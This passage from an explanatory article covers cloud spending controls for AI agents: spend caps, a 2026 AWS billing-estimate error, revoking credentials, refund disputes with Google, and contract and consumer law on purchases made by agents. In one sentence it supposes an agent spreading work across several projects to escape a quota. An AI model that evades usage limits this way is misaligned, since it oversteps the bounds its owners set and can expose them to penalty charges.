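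A spending limit that takes the service offline seems right for new accounts and experiments, where few people would notice an outage. For a live service, it depends on what an hour offline costs. A shop that earns $2,000 an hour loses more by going offline than by letting a faulty program spend $500 an hour while someone looks for the cause, but a site that earns $5 an hour should go offline.

Heaton recommends sorting services into those that should stop when they reach a spending cap and those that must stay up. An agent's experiments nearly always belong in the first group. A cap causes problems mainly when the agent shares an account or project with a live service, because it then applies to both. Separating them lets a company stop the agent and keep the live service running.

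Shut-offs also differ in how much they affect. Before Google introduced its caps, some customers built their own by removing the payment method from a project (McMullin and Gupta, 2026, *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*). Aleinikov warns that unlinking a project from its billing account affects everything in it, including databases and storage. A policy that only blocks new resources is less drastic, but existing servers keep incurring charges.

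### When the billing data is wrong

An automatic shut-off can also act on a false figure. From the evening of 16 July 2026 until the morning of 18 July, AWS showed customers inflated cost estimates. In an *Ask HN* post on the forum Hacker News, mstolpm reported a forecast of $3,005,575,870.47 for an almost unused account with a $5 budget. Other customers saw estimates in the trillions of dollars. The error did not affect invoices.

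AWS said that a configuration change had broken the data used to convert units when calculating charges (quoted in The Stack, 2026). An internal alarm detected the problem within eight minutes but didn't stop the calculations or alert the engineers, who learned of it from customers about four and a half hours later. AWS acknowledged that it may have sent false budget and anomaly alerts.

Some customers acted before they knew the figures were wrong. The customer with the $3 billion forecast disabled all access roles and deleted every resource they knew of. The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* quotes another customer who "panicked and destroyed everything on this account".

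It is less clear whether any automatic shut-offs did the same. The technology site tbreak wrote that systems set to react to such alerts could in theory have paused services. No customer appears to have publicly reported that this happened, but a company might not announce that its own script had switched off its servers. AWS lets customers attach an automatic action to a budget, such as denying permission to create resources, and those actions depend on the same cost data as the alerts.

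A Hacker News commenter pointed out that the error could have caused a global outage if AWS had offered hard caps. AWS announced its spend limits two months later and describes them as a type of budget. It has not said publicly whether a similar error would now pause every project with a limit.

A company that builds its own shut-off can compare the reported cost with the most the account could spend. If the quotas and permissions allow no more than $50 a day, a forecast of $3 billion must be wrong, and the program should ask a person instead of acting. This check might miss a bill reported as $400 instead of $40, and The Stack notes that some customers saw increases that were large but believable.

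The first automatic step should therefore be easy to undo, such as blocking new resources or disabling the agent's key. If the reported charge is wrong, the agent has lost a few hours. Deleting the agent's database should wait until someone confirms the charge in a second source, such as the list of running resources.

### A recommended order for an agent's account

An agent may spend the money before the first budget alert arrives, so it makes more sense to start with controls that prevent spending. Convective's list of controls for AWS starts with a budget alert instead.

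1. **Create a separate account or project for the agent, with its own keys.** Don't give it permission to change billing settings, quotas or its own policies. On Google Cloud, for example, anyone with the permission `billing.resourcebudgets.configureSpendCap` may be able to lift a cap.
2. **Allow only what the task needs.** Block other regions, large server types, expensive models, subscriptions, reservations and new API keys.
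3. **Set quotas and maximum sizes close to the expected use.** Multiply each quota by its price to find the highest hourly cost it allows.
4. **Turn on hard caps before the agent starts.** Use the provider's spend cap where one exists, or prepaid credit without automatic top-up. Set the cap below the amount the company can accept, to allow for the delay.
5. **Give every key and resource an expiry time.** Choose one that leaves a little time after the planned end of the task.
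6. **Send alerts for creation events to at least two people.** At least one of them should be able to disable the agent's key at night and on weekends.
7. **Add a budget alert and anomaly detection.** They can catch slow charges that the other controls miss, such as storage that keeps growing.
8. **Test the limits.** Set a cap of a few dollars, let the agent run into it, and check that the spending stops and the right person gets a message.

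A small experiment with one language model may need only its own key, a hard cap and an expiry date. An agent that can create cloud resources needs the full list. If no cap covers those resources, as with virtual machines on Google Cloud, the permissions and quotas must be strict enough that the company could afford a full weekend of spending at the highest rate they allow.

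## Ending a charge and dealing with the bill

When an unexpected charge appears, someone first has to stop it from growing, and only then work out who pays. An agent that is still running can recreate whatever a person deletes, and deleting things too early can destroy the evidence for a refund request. This order avoids both problems:

1. Stop the agent, any agents it started and any schedule that would restart it.
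2. Disable its credentials.
3. List everything it created, in every region.
4. Save the API logs, the agent's conversation history and the approval prompts.
5. Delete the resources, including the addresses, disks and backups that came with them.
6. Turn off renewals and cancel subscriptions.
7. Open a billing case with the provider.
8. Check the costs again two days later and on the next invoice.

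If a few large servers cause most of the spending, it makes sense to stop them right after step 2. A stopped server keeps its disk, so most of the evidence on it survives.

### Disabling the agent's credentials

AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity* recommends deactivating an access key before deleting it, in case a live application still needs the key. Revoking temporary credentials takes a separate step.

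On Google Cloud, deleting the key of a service account (an identity for software) may not end a program's access, because the program may already have exchanged the key for a short-lived token. According to Google Cloud, nobody can revoke such a token. It remains valid for up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the company has extended the limit. Blocking the token requires disabling or deleting the service account, or applying a policy that denies the account access.

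Google's ordinary API keys have a different delay. Leon (2026), *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, describes ten trials in which researchers deleted a key and sent three to five requests a second until Google stopped accepting it. This took between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. At the rate charges built up in the $82,314 Gemini theft, 23 minutes would cost about $657. Newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds.

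Google at first declined to fix the delay, but reopened the report in May 2026 as an urgent bug. Unless Google confirms a fix, Leon's advice to allow 30 minutes and watch the key's usage is sensible. If nothing else in the project needs Gemini, disabling the API as well is a reasonable precaution.

### Finding everything it created

The log of API calls is the best starting point. This command lists calls made with one AWS access key since a given time:

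```text
aws cloudtrail lookup-events \
  --region us-east-1 \
  --start-time 2026-12-04T00:00:00Z \
  --lookup-attributes \
    AttributeKey=AccessKeyId,AttributeValue=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
```

Someone has to repeat the search for every region, including those the company has never used. A search by tag is quicker but misses anything the agent did not tag. The log may also show new keys, users or roles, which could let the agent or a thief back in after the clean-up.

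Before deleting a server that might be needed as evidence, the customer can save a snapshot, a copy of the server's disk. At $0.05 per GB-month, the rate in an AWS example, a 20 GB snapshot costs about $1 a month.

### Why charges continue after a shutdown

| Action | What can still cost money |
|---|---|
| Stopping a server | Its disks and reserved address |
| Terminating a server | Its reserved address, snapshots and any disks set to remain |
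| Deleting a template's stack | Backups, and anything the agent created outside the template |
| Disabling a region | Everything still in the region |
| Closing the account | Reservations, savings plans and Marketplace subscriptions |

AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* warns that customers still pay for resources in a disabled region, even though they cannot reach them. To stop the charges, they have to enable the region again, delete the resources and then disable the region.

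Some services replace resources that a customer shuts down manually. Elastic Beanstalk, which runs web applications on AWS, treats a stopped server as a fault and starts a new one, so the customer has to terminate the Beanstalk environment first. It is generally safest to delete a resource through the service that created it.

Deleting a stack often leaves a database backup behind. For a standalone database, AWS's template service takes a final snapshot by default, and the customer pays to store it until someone deletes it. In the shop example, the cost statement listed a leftover backup as unknown. Looking up the template's `DeletionPolicy` setting would have shown whether to expect one.

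Deleting a snapshot may save less than its size suggests. In AWS's example, the first snapshot of a disk holds 10 GiB. A second one adds only the 4 GiB that have changed and relies on the first for the other 6. Together they cost $0.70 a month. If the customer deletes the first snapshot, AWS keeps the 6 GiB that the second one needs, so the bill falls only to $0.50.

According to AWS, a customer who closes an account still pays for reserved servers and savings plans until their terms end, and has to cancel Marketplace subscriptions separately. AWS also warns that if the customer reopens the account before it is permanently closed, charges restart for any services left in it. Last Week in AWS's *An AWS Free Tier Bill Shock* advises closing an account only after AWS has reversed the disputed charges.

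### Asking the provider for relief

Neither AWS nor Google promises a refund for unwanted usage in its billing help. AWS tells customers to appeal to its support team. Google's terms are stricter. It bills all usage until the resources actually shut down, even if someone broke into the account, and considers adjustments case by case (Google Cloud, *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*). Google has made one broader promise, which is to cover the costs of cryptocurrency-mining attacks (Weiss, 2023, *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*). That promise would not help a customer whose own agent created too many servers.

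The stolen-key cases of 2026 give some idea of how Google uses its discretion:

| Customer | Disputed amount | Last reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Interview-preparation company | $10,138 | Refused, then reimbursed |
| Owner of a small web app | $9,337 | Refused, then 75% credited |
| Indian education start-up | About $80,000 | 75% credited |
| Swedish health company | Over SEK 200,000 | About SEK 191,000 credited, no cash received |
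| Brazilian tyre shop | About $14,000 | No decision |
| Mexican software firm | $82,314 | No adjustment offered |

Google told the interview-preparation company that it had found no evidence of fraud. Johnson reports that Google reimbursed the company and one other customer after The Register published their stories. For the Mexican firm, the last row shows where the case stood when Maruccia described it in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Google may have changed its mind since.

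The other results come from customers' own forum posts. In *[CRITICAL-BUG] Massive Overbilling by Gemini API ($9,337.48)* (2026), the web app's owner writes that Google's security team had classified the account as hijacked, while the team handling the claim was "unable to confirm fraudulent activity". After support linked the two cases, Google granted a goodwill credit of $7,039.56, which it called the maximum allowable. It may therefore help a customer with both a security case and a billing case to ask support to connect them.

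The Indian start-up, which replied to the tyre shop's thread, also had 75% of its bill adjusted. In the Swedish case, Google withheld 25% under "shared security guidelines", according to Gustafsson (2026) in *Production project hijacked April 23, 200,000+ SEK fraud, 5 open support cases*. The three similar figures suggest that Google has an internal ceiling on adjustments for stolen keys, but it has not published one. Any ceiling may also vary by type of case. NeroAmy, a developer overcharged because of a fault in Google's system, was offered 90% as the "absolute maximum", according to *Following up on closed billing bug thread*. A billing specialist began crediting the rest after the developer complained on the forum.

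A credit does not return money the customer has already paid. By 1 July, Gustafsson had received credit notes but none of the SEK 47,836 that had left the company's bank account. Lúcio, the tyre shop's owner, calculates in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) that a business of its size would need about five years to use up such a credit. A customer who has already paid should ask for a refund to the original payment method.

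Disputing the charge with the bank may recover the cash sooner, but it does not necessarily cancel the debt. If the bank sides with the customer and Google disagrees, Google Cloud records the amount as an overdue balance, which can lead to account restrictions. Similarly, blocking the card does not stop the usage. Google charged the tyre shop's card four times in 31 minutes, for a total of R$37,000. The next payment failed because the card had reached its limit, but the usage continued.

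Because billing lags behind usage, the first evidence has to come from usage logs. When Lúcio contacted support within hours of the attack, the support agent could not yet see any unusual costs. Lúcio later used Google's monitoring data to trace 593,546 of about 594,000 calls to one old Maps key, but the thread reports no decision. Early totals can also be far too low. Gustafsson's rose from about SEK 61,100 to more than SEK 200,000 as delayed usage appeared.

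The University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* lists the details staff should provide when requesting a refund: the account number, the start and end dates, the services involved, how people access them, who uses them and the reason for the request. For a charge caused by an agent, it helps to add what the user asked for, what the approver saw and when someone stopped the agent.

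These cases don't show how often Google grants relief, because customers who quickly get their money back have little reason to post. They also involve theft or a provider's mistake. Someone whose own agent made the calls with a valid key has a weaker argument, although AWS reduced the DN42 bill by about 71%. For a company, budgeting for the full amount is safer than counting on a refund.

### What the contract says about unwanted usage

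The customer usually owes the money. AWS's customer agreement has for years made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. That would normally include an agent's mistakes. The customer could try to recover the cost from the agent's developer, but software contracts often cap the developer's liability at a low amount.

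Trying to get around usage limits can increase the bill. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a September change that lets Google bill for a full month of usage in cases of "Customer Malfeasance". ConductAtlas says this includes avoiding fees and circumventing usage limits. An agent that spreads work across several projects to escape a quota might expose its owner to this charge, so the owner should check the current terms.

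When an agent buys from a new seller, there may be no earlier agreement to rely on. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers this situation. Captain Compliance's *Your AI Just Bought Something. Now What?* reports that 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, which covers both simple ordering scripts and AI agents.

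Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users. A lack of human review is therefore not enough to escape a contract. But section 14 doesn't settle every dispute about an agent that ignored its instructions. Arizona Legislature's version, *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts*, leaves the contract's terms to the other law that applies to it.

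Section 10 of UETA also sometimes lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a seller's automated system and the system gave them no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. The rule fits agents poorly because the program makes the error, not the individual, and a server that has already run may count as a benefit.

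### Consumer rules on consent to a charge

The European Union requires clearer consent. Under Article 8(2) of its Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must make sure consumers explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay. If they order by pressing a button, the button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller breaks either rule, the contract does not bind the consumer. In the *Conny* case in 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules apply even if payment depends on a later condition, which could matter for services that charge only after use.

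The rule protects individuals acting outside their trade or profession, so it doesn't cover a company's AWS account. A hobbyist might qualify, but a call that creates a server on an existing account may not count as a new order. It is also unclear whether an agent pressing the button counts as the consumer's explicit acknowledgement.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken action against app stores that charged parents for purchases by their children. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. A federal court ruled against Amazon in 2016 for billing customers without their informed consent. The FTC said Apple had not told parents that entering a password let a child make more purchases for 15 minutes without another prompt.

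Permanent approval in an agent's host works similarly, because approving once allows later charges the user has not seen. However, the FTC cases concerned consumer purchases in apps, not API calls. A business customer would not necessarily be excluded, since the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in other cases. But a company that deliberately gave an agent its cloud credentials would have a harder case to make than a parent whose child bought game coins.

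It is unclear whether any court or regulator has yet ruled on a charge caused by an AI agent, but an older case about simpler software gives some guidance. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to let a trading platform cancel trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether a legally relevant mistake had occurred, the court looked at what the programmer had known. Those programs followed fixed rules, but nobody writes out an AI agent's decisions in advance, so a court may have to look instead at what the user asked for and approved.
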